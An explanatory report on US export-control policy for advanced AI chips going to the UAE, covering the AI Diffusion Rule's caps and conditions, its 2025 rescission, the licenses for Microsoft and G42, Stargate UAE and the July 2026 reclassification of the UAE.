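# US AI Chip Export Policy Toward the UAE, from the AI Diffusion Rule to the 2025 Approvals

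## Chip licensing for the UAE and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a small and wealthy oil exporter in the Gulf, is building some of the largest data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) outside the United States and China. Most of the chips for them come from US companies, especially Nvidia, and US law lets the government control their export. US policy on these exports changed three times in eighteen months. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule that capped chip sales to most countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, negotiated an agreement with the UAE and then licensed chips for Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. In July 2026 a new rule replaced most of that licensing with a list of approved recipients. The dispute over the sales has stayed much the same. Supporters think the sales tie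 a rich partner to American technology, while critics worry that they give China a way to reach chips it can't buy directly.

### Licenses and Country Groups

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian goods, "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications, and some military items. Most exports under the EAR need no permission. For those that do, the exporter applies to BIS for an export license, which allows it to send a named item to a named recipient, usually with conditions. The regulations also cover goods made abroad with US technology, so they apply to Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

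How strictly BIS treats an export depends partly on its destination, and the EAR sort destinations into Country Groups. Countries in Group A:5 get the most favorable treatment. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and Group D:4 holds countries that raise concerns about missile technology. The UAE was in D:4 until July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 (the missile list) and D:5, except for countries that also belonged to A:5 or A:6. Nvidia had already told investors in August 2023 that the government wanted licenses for some of its Middle Eastern customers. From late 2023, an exporter generally needed a license to ship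 Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI models at the time, to Abu Dhabi but not to Switzerland.

### G42 and Microsoft's investment

The most important Emirati buyer was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with a cloud subsidiary called Core42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The company had used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US trade restrictions since 2019. G42 had also worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and its investment arm held stakes in Chinese technology firms. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42.

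G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in late 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both American and Chinese partners. G42's investment arm also sold its Chinese holdings. In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud.

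Unusually for a private investment, the deal came with an assurance agreement that the companies negotiated in consultation with both governments. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and meet security standards, and Microsoft could seek financial penalties in a London arbitration court if G42 failed to do so. Washington thus had commitments from the UAE's leading AI company, but they covered only that company, and Microsoft held the contractual means of enforcing them. BIS tried to set general terms for the same problem in the AI Diffusion Rule.

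### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. According to the rule, training the most capable AI models takes very large clusters of advanced chips. The training produces model weights, which are numbers that a thief can copy and send anywhere in an instant. BIS concluded that it should influence where the largest clusters are located and where companies store the most valuable weights. It also wanted foreign firms to have enough computing power for ordinary commercial uses, and American firms to keep their lead.

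BIS cited evidence of leakage from press and other public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It did not estimate how many chips they had bought this way, and its explanation did not single out the UAE.

The rule's first step was a license requirement for advanced AI chips going to any country in the world. BIS then softened or hardened that requirement according to the destination:

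- **The most trusted countries**, often called tier one, were the United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Companies there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would respect certain limits on use and resale. The ultimate parent company also had to have its headquarters in one of these countries, so a French subsidiary of G42 would not have qualified.
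- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau** kept the strict treatment they already had. BIS would presume that it should deny an application.
- **Everyone else**, or tier two, faced a numerical cap. The UAE fell here.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a move from controls focused on China to a system governing how many chips a country could import, where they could go and how their owners had to secure them. That description fits much of tier two. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the cap applied to every country in the tier, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, and Swiss buyers had not needed licenses before. Buyers in the UAE, however, already needed BIS approval for each shipment. For them, the rule added a presumption of approval up to a published cap and a policy of denial above it.

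### What the cap meant in chips

BIS set the cap for each tier-two country at a total of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) from 2025 through 2027. TPP, the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length keeps the comparison even, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers.

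Nvidia rates the version of the H100 that goes into large data centers at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. (Its marketing often gives a figure twice as high, which assumes that half the entries in a calculation are zeros. The EAR measure excludes that shortcut.) The sum is then:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

At 8-bit precision the H100 runs about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is nearly the same. Rhodium Group also calculates a total of roughly 50,000 H100s. The UAE's three-year national allowance was therefore about half the size of the cluster of about 100,000 H100s that Elon Musk's company xAI had assembled in Memphis during 2024.

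The cap counted computing power, so it would allow fewer chips as they improved. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, has a TPP of around 36,000, and a cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed about 22,000 of them. Chips below the control threshold did not count toward the cap. That threshold was a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips with high performance for their size.

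The cap was looser than its headline figure. It counted only chips delivered from 2025 on and still installed in the country, so a chip that failed or left the country made room for another. BIS could double a country's allowance, to roughly 100,000 H100s, if its government gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licenses would normally last one year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the national allowance for chips it might never buy.

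An exception for small orders let a single end owner receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*. BIS meant this for universities, hospitals and companies with no plan to train frontier models, though it didn't restrict it to them. The seller had to ship directly to the owner and notify BIS.

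It is unclear whether Emirati buyers could have used that exception. Its text excluded only Macau, the D:5 countries and companies with parents in those places. But another section of the regulations listed the only exceptions available for advanced chips bound for D:4 countries, and the small-order exception was not on the list. In the explanation published with the rule, BIS described the exception as available throughout tier two, which suggests that Emirati buyers were eligible.

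### Validated end users

The country cap attracted most of the attention, but the UAE could have obtained more chips through data center operators with validated end user status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves companies with this status in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened the status to data centers in October 2024, and the January rule split it into universal and national versions. Chips received under either version did not count toward the country cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company whose purchases stop counting against its host country's allowance once it gains national status.

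Universal status was for companies with headquarters in tier one, such as Microsoft. One authorization would let such a company build data centers anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, with 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new site. The limits applied to the share of its advanced AI computing power that it placed abroad:

- no more than 25% outside tier one;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside tier one;
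- for US companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

A US company owning the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in tier-two countries, including up to 70,000 (7%) in the UAE. The 7% limit would have applied to each American cloud company separately, so the UAE's total through this route would have depended on how many companies operated there and how fast they grew in the United States.

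Tier-two companies, including G42, could obtain national status one country at a time. Under this status, BIS set each company an absolute ceiling in each country and raised it every quarter. The last column converts these ceilings to H100 equivalents using the H100 figure above.

| Period | Ceiling per company, per country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
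| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

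These are running totals, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 in the following quarter. The conversions are so close to round numbers that BIS probably started from H100 counts and worked backward. The agency said it aimed for clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models would need.

National validated end user status for G42 would have allowed the UAE the most chips. G42's 2027 ceiling would have been more than six times the basic country cap, and an American company would have needed about 4.6 million H100 equivalents worldwide before its 7% share matched it. BIS also did not limit the number of national validated end users in a country, so a second Emirati company could have applied for the same ceiling. The 50,000-chip cap covered only purchases by companies without validated status, so the common description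 of the rule as a 50,000-chip limit on the UAE is wrong, or at least incomplete.

The rule also limited what G42 could have done with those chips. It controlled the weights of closed AI models, whose developers do not publish them, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Without special permission, no validated end user could train such a model in the UAE, and G42 could not store the weights of one in its own facilities. A data center that Microsoft owned or operated in the UAE could hold them if it met the security standards. Running models for customers remained legal, as did using American models over the internet through an application programming interface (API). So G42 had a higher limit on chips, while an American operator was better placed to host the best American models. An Emirati government that wanted both the chips and the models would probably have pursued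 both routes.

### What the security terms required

To gain validated status, a company had to accept 19 numbered conditions, several of which were directly relevant to G42's history. Applicants had to show the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that they no longer depended on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries. They also had to stop using equipment on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks, which includes Huawei's. Applicants had to report joint ventures with Chinese companies and most Chinese ownership stakes or loans, and BIS would check whether anyone in China could influence the business.

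Staff who had worked for the Chinese government or military, or for any company on the Entity List (the BIS blacklist of foreign organizations), were to have no unescorted access to the data center. Huawei has been on that list since 2019, so a strict reading would have denied its former engineers such access. Staff who had worked for Chinese companies not on the list needed extra vetting.

G42 could also have had trouble with the condition that the company and its parents have no ties to "military end users", which BIS did not limit to the armed forces of China or other adversaries. It is unclear how BIS would have applied this to a company under the UAE's national security adviser. It might have read the condition narrowly, or settled the point in talks with the Emirati government. Such talks looked necessary anyway, because the conditions made national status depend on an arrangement between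 the two governments, although another part of the rule said only that Washington "may" seek assurances first.

BIS required data centers to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's program for approving cloud services that hold federal data. An accredited outside assessor would certify compliance every year. BIS also required a server core without windows and either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

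Other terms dealt with diversion, the physical movement of exported chips to a forbidden user or country. The operator had to document custody of the chips in transit, count them on arrival and report any loss or tampering within 30 days. Twice a year it had to send BIS an inventory, and a national validated end user had to include a list of its current customers. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could verify that the chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a long delay would suggest that someone had moved the chips.

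These location checks would do little to stop a Chinese customer from renting computing power over the internet. The rule relied on the customer lists, the restriction on frontier training and a ban on supporting Chinese military or intelligence bodies to address that risk. All three depend on operators knowing who their customers really are.

### Which parts took effect, and when

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule effective on January 13, 2025, but gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it, including the new worldwide license requirement. BIS explained that the license exceptions and authorizations applied on publication so that companies able to move quickly could use them. It also began counting licensed chips against the country caps from the start of 2025. The May deadline made little difference for the UAE because the older license requirement for exports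 there stayed in force throughout.

Three of the 19 conditions (the FedRAMP High standard, the AI-specific cybersecurity measures and the personnel vetting) had a later deadline of January 15, 2026. An applicant in 2025 only had to certify that it would meet them by then. In principle, G42 could have installed up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, before the most demanding protections became compulsory, though BIS could still ask for more protections before approving a national applicant.

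On May 13, two days before the main compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS also told its enforcement officials not to apply it. UAE buyers went back to seeking licenses under the 2023 requirement, with no published figure for how many chips they could expect.

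## The rescission and the May 2025 agreement with the UAE

### What the Commerce Department announced

The Commerce Department set the AI Diffusion Rule aside with a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The web version appeared on May 13, 2025, and a PDF was dated May 12. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and later issue a replacement, but gave no date for either.

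BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That last complaint applies more to Switzerland or Poland than to the UAE, whose buyers already needed licenses. The UAE still had reason to dislike a rule that ranked it below 18 US partners and limited its plans. American industry was divided, with several large technology companies publicly criticizing the rule and some AI companies supporting it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

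On the same day, BIS issued three guidance documents aimed at China, including one on Chinese AI chips. US export rules forbid anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that someone broke those rules in making or shipping it. BIS said it would presume such a violation for several chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. An Emirati data center that installed them would therefore risk US penalties, which made it harder for the UAE to turn to Huawei if Washington refused to approve US chip sales.

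The guidance on training AI models mattered more for data centers that rent out computing power. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* explains that a seller might need a license if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in China, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not protect itself by asking no questions. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule. The license warning would probably not have covered a Chinese retailer training a shopping assistant on rented chips in Abu Dhabi, because the model would have had no military or weapons use.

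The last document, on diversion, listed 11 warning signs and seven recommended checks. The warning signs included customers who placed their first orders after the October 2022 controls, and residential delivery addresses. The document made recommendations to sellers, whereas the abandoned rule had set binding conditions for validated end users.

### What stayed in force for the UAE

The rescission removed the UAE's cap but not its license requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule had merged the 2023 license requirement, which covered the UAE as a D:4 country, into a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it went back to applying the 2023 one.

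The text of the regulations did not change. In its July 2026 rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS acknowledged that the EAR still contained the worldwide requirement. It was enforcing that requirement only for destinations in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (unless they were also in A:5 or A:6), and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. An exporter who read only the regulations would have thought that a shipment to Switzerland needed a license. A shipment to Abu Dhabi needed one under both the regulations and the enforcement policy.

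A year after the rescission, exporters were asking whether the license requirement for Chinese companies had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, clarified that the requirement had existed since November 2023 and still applied wherever a Chinese company's subsidiary was located.

After the rescission, Emirati applicants had a less clear idea of what to expect. Kirkland & Ellis described the older policy as a presumption of approval for buyers without a parent company from China or another D:5 country. That policy specified no published quantity, and Bloomberg had reported in 2024 that officials were slowing large chip exports to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. Without the AI Diffusion Rule's ceilings, G42's supply depended on individual license decisions and on what the two governments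 could negotiate.

### The formal repeal

The promised regulation took eighteen months. BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the rule as a partial repeal and a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad.

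Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. Commerce replied that it had only begun a rulemaking and was using its normal discretion over enforcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, so there was nothing to review. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every exporter, and suspended both the duties and the license exceptions that the rule had created. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted the order to Congress and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

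GAO cannot compel an agency to comply, and in July BIS was still describing the same enforcement policy. The dispute had little practical effect for the UAE, since exporters needed licenses under either reading.

BIS finally repealed the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removed most of the old text. It dropped the controls on AI model weights but kept the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. The new rule has no tiers or country caps. It restores the license requirement for the D groups, adds five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) and restricts remote access by Chinese companies.

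### The campus and the investment pledges

In May 2025, lawyers at Steptoe and Kirkland & Ellis noted speculation that countries would now negotiate individually with Washington for chips. The UAE reached a deal within two days of the rescission announcement. On May 15, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, he and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced plans for a ten-square-mile AI campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. G42 would build it, and American companies would help run it. By comparison, the largest data center operating anywhere in September 2026 had just under 1 gigawatt of power for its computers.

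A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco announced Stargate UAE, the first named project on the campus. G42 would build the 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The companies planned to use Nvidia's GB300 systems and expected the first 200 megawatts to start up in 2026.

In return, according to the White House, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In March 2025, the UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, more than twice its annual economic output. The White House also counted more than $200 billion in commercial deals from the visit. These are long-term statements of intent, and the announcements did not specify what would happen if the money did not arrive. In its July 2026 notice, BIS valued Emirati direct investment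 in the United States at over $1 trillion, without explaining how much of that the UAE had already spent.

The governments were more definite about the framework than about its details. BIS describes it as a technology cooperation deal that the two countries "entered into" in May 2025. The framework did not authorize any shipments, because each one still needed a license. Reuters reported in June that the framework was far from settled because US officials still had security concerns.

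### The 500,000-chip figure

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing people familiar with a draft of the agreement, that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 through at least 2027, and possibly to 2030. One fifth, or 100,000 a year, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The sources said the terms could still change. The 500,000 figure is the best-known number in the agreement, but neither government confirmed it when announcing the campus, so it is best read as a negotiating position or, at most, a planned ceiling.

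It does fit the size of the campus. A rack of 72 GB300-generation chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip:

500,000 chips × 2 kilowatts ≈ 1 gigawatt

A full year's allotment would therefore use about as much power as Stargate UAE, not counting most of the cooling, and five years of deliveries would fill the campus. The first 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips.

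How far this exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's limits depends on which limit is used. If all 500,000 chips were B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, one year's imports would total 18 billion TPP, 23 times the basic three-year cap for the whole country. But that cap did not count chips belonging to validated end users, so it is fairer to compare the imports with what G42 and the American companies could have obtained with validated status.

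Under the reported deal, G42 would have received 100,000 B200s a year from 2025 through 2027, for a total of 10.8 billion TPP. The Biden rule's ceiling for a national validated end user in 2027 was about 5.1 billion TPP. The deal would have given G42 roughly twice as much computing power as the rule allowed, even if BIS had granted G42 that status.

The American companies' share of 400,000 chips a year is equivalent to about 910,000 H100s. Together, the companies would have needed around 13 million H100 equivalents worldwide to place one year's deliveries in the UAE under the 7% limit. To continue at that rate for several more years, they would have had to add far more capacity outside the UAE. The reported deal was much more generous than the old rule, but for G42 the factor was closer to 2 than to the 23 that the country cap suggests.

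### The security terms

Neither government published the full text when it announced the framework, and in July 2026 BIS cited it without listing its terms. Outsiders have had to piece the terms together from official statements made during the visit and from the companies' disclosures.

In the clearest commitment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Stargate UAE follows that model. An American operator has its own staff on site and much to lose in the United States if it breaks export law. But G42 was to build the campus, and Reuters reported that G42 would also receive its own chips. It is unclear from Lutnick's statement who would operate those.

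The January rule's limits on training frontier models in the UAE and storing their weights there also lost force in May 2025. The public statements about the framework contained no replacement for either limit. BIS could still impose limits through license conditions.

The governments promised stronger "know your customer" checks and reserved the campus's computing power for large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers. They did not publish the criteria for approval or say who would review a provider's customers. Under the January rule, BIS would have received regular customer lists.

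Customer checks were unusually important because of a gap in US law. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. When the UAE framework was announced, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy. Only license conditions, the operators' own promises and the May guidance on military uses limited such rentals.

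The November 2026 rule narrowed that gap. It requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data center anywhere supplying more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The rule also covers chips already in place if the operator later takes on such customers, but it exempts commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops. BIS put the control in part 744 of the EAR. It had said in July that approved Emirati recipients must still obey that part, so G42 should need a license too.

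The White House also announced "strong protections" against the physical diversion of chips but gave no procedures comparable to the custody records, inventories and location checks in the January rule. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, but BIS has not said how often anyone inspects the data centers under the framework.

The UAE also agreed to align its national security regulations with those of the United States. This goes beyond what an operator can promise, because the Emirati government can search warehouses and prosecute trading companies that have no contract with Microsoft or G42. The January rule left such commitments to later talks between governments. By July 2026 BIS was calling the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls, though its notice gave no supporting figures on seizures, prosecutions or refused shipments.

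G42 says its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, includes controls on cybersecurity, physical access, customers and the handling of US technology. Some of these overlap with the January conditions, but those conditions required an outside assessor to certify compliance, which is stronger evidence than a company's description of its own controls.

In 2025, CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, saw significant gaps in governance and oversight in the UAE and Saudi partnerships. Some of the missing detail may exist in confidential documents. US law generally protects license applications and their conditions from disclosure, so BIS could hold G42 to terms at least as strict as the January standards without the public being able to check.

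## The licenses for Microsoft and G42, and the 2026 rule that followed

### Six months without chips for G42

The May 2025 framework promised the UAE very large numbers of chips, but BIS still had to license each export, and G42 waited six months for an approval. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) attributes the delay to slow licensing and disagreements inside the US government. The Commerce Department reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges before it would authorize sales. The State Department hinted at worries about transferring sensitive technology, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence agencies about the UAE's relationship with China. The UAE could meet the Commerce Department's demand by committing money, but it had no equally quick way to address suspicions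 about China.

Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives traveled to Washington repeatedly during 2025 to ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials for chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 was also building computing capacity in the United States and working with other American chip companies, including AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. The EAR cover any advanced AI chip made with US technology, so G42 would have faced the same licensing problem with chips from those companies. Its US data centers avoided the problem because the chips never left the country.

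### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft got its chips sooner. In a November 2025 statement, Microsoft disclosed what each administration had allowed it to ship to the UAE:

- Under licenses from the Biden administration, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips.
- In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time in the form of GB300s.

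Counting in A100s, a chip from 2020, makes the numbers look large. A GB300 has the computing power of roughly 8 to 12 A100s, depending on the precision of the calculation, so the September licenses covered about 5,000 to 7,500 actual chips. Some press coverage treated the A100 equivalents as actual chips, including *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press story in Fortune that described the shipment as more than 60,000 Nvidia chips.

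Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would put the new chips in its own data centers in the UAE, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. The chips had not yet shipped in early November, but Smith expected them to ship "in a matter of months". Microsoft said it was using the chips it already had there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, to run its own Copilot products, and to work with G42 in serving Emirati businesses and public bodies. G42 and the Emirati government could benefit from the computing power while an American company kept the hardware. The licenses came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards", which Microsoft did not describe.

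Other American operators may have received approvals at about the same time. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, after the Emiratis made concrete plans for matching investment in the United States. G42 was not among the recipients. The total may include Microsoft's licenses, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

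### The first large approval for G42 itself

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open at the time. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to build for.

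The approval covered about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought, but G42 would own these chips itself. Under the Microsoft licenses, an American company was responsible for the chips, and most of its business, staff and assets were within reach of US courts. G42 is an Emirati company whose investors include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. If BIS suspected G42 of breaking its license, it would need cooperation from a government whose security policy G42's chairman runs. BIS could still refuse further chips, which was a serious threat to a company that had already given up Huawei.

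G42 said its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the new chips. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had also agreed to build a "common operating picture". This would let US officials confirm that nobody was using its UAE clusters in breach of American export rules. It could be a stronger check than a periodic inventory, which can't reveal who is renting the chips. It is unclear how much US officials can see in practice, and whether the system can identify a customer hiding behind a shell company.

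### 35,000 chips on a common scale

TPP, the measure behind the AI Diffusion Rule's caps, makes it possible to compare these approvals. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 and rates a rack at 1,080 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, without the shortcut that skips zeros. That works out at 15,000 trillion operations per second for each chip:

15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP per chip

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

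G42's approval was therefore about 2.7 times the old three-year country cap of 790 million TPP. The EAR base TPP on whichever bit length gives the highest result, which for the GB300 is 4 bits. Companies use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. At 8 or 16 bits, which are more common in training, the chip's TPP is closer to 40,000 and the total is 1.4 billion, or 1.8 times the cap.

| Approval or site | Stated quantity | TPP | Compared with the old country cap |
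|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft, Biden administration | 21,500 A100s | 107 million | 0.14 times |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 A100s | 302 million | 0.38 times |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 2.7 times |
| A 1-gigawatt site filled with GB300s | 500,000 GB300s | 30 billion | 38 times |

(The Microsoft rows use 4,992 TPP for an A100. Microsoft did not explain how it calculated its equivalents.)

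The separate ceiling for validated end users is a fairer comparison for G42. With national validated status, the company could have held about 1.6 billion TPP in the UAE by the end of 2025 and 2.7 billion by the middle of 2026. The November approval falls between those ceilings on the 4-bit figure and below both on the 8-bit figure. So the first sale to G42 was roughly as large as the Biden rule would have allowed for a successful applicant.

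The approval was small next to the campus. The Middle East Institute estimates that a 1-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, so the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 would meet about 7% of that need. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they would draw around 70 megawatts, and Just Security estimates that they would fill a 100-megawatt data center. The first stage of Stargate UAE, at 200 megawatts, needs about 100,000 chips.

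All of this assumes one "GB300" is one processor. Nvidia also uses the name for a module that combines two Blackwell processors with a conventional one. If Commerce was counting modules, G42 could have bought 70,000 processors, which would total 4.2 billion TPP and use about 140 megawatts. The department called them "Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", so the lower count is more likely. The word "equivalent" also adds some uncertainty. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) took it to mean equivalent computing power, which would let G42 choose a different mix of chips, but Commerce did not publish a conversion formula.

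### What has arrived and what is running

The best-documented chips are the oldest, the 21,500 A100 equivalents that Microsoft had in the UAE by November 2025. G42's chips are much less well documented. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online. By the calculation above, the November approval covered only about a third of the chips for that stage, so the rest had to come under other licenses or through an American partner. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" had reached G42 before July 2026, but doesn't give the number of chips.

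By mid-November 2026 there was no public sign that any part of Stargate UAE was operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data center directory, was updated on November 18 and lists the site's current power as 0 megawatts. Epoch projects that two buildings with 200 megawatts, or the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, will start up in December 2026, and that the full gigawatt will follow in January 2028. But its latest satellite image was a year old and showed two partly finished buildings, so the zero reflects a lack of evidence that the site is running. The December date is an extrapolation from before the war with Iran. In late October, G42 still expected the first stage to open in 2026 but had not named a date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

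The war gives good reason to doubt that schedule. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states hosting American forces, damaging two Amazon data centers in the UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base that US aircraft use. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report from September that planners were replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, or how it would affect cost and schedule.

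The timetable would have been tight even in peacetime. According to Just Security, a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took 22 months on average to connect before the war. Epoch dates the first land clearing at Stargate UAE to June 2025, so at that pace it would be ready around April 2027. Judging by satellite imagery that Just Security cites, construction has continued during the fighting, though probably more slowly.

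### The July 2026 rule

The war also brought the UAE closer to Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting began. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 and into A:5. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. BIS also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

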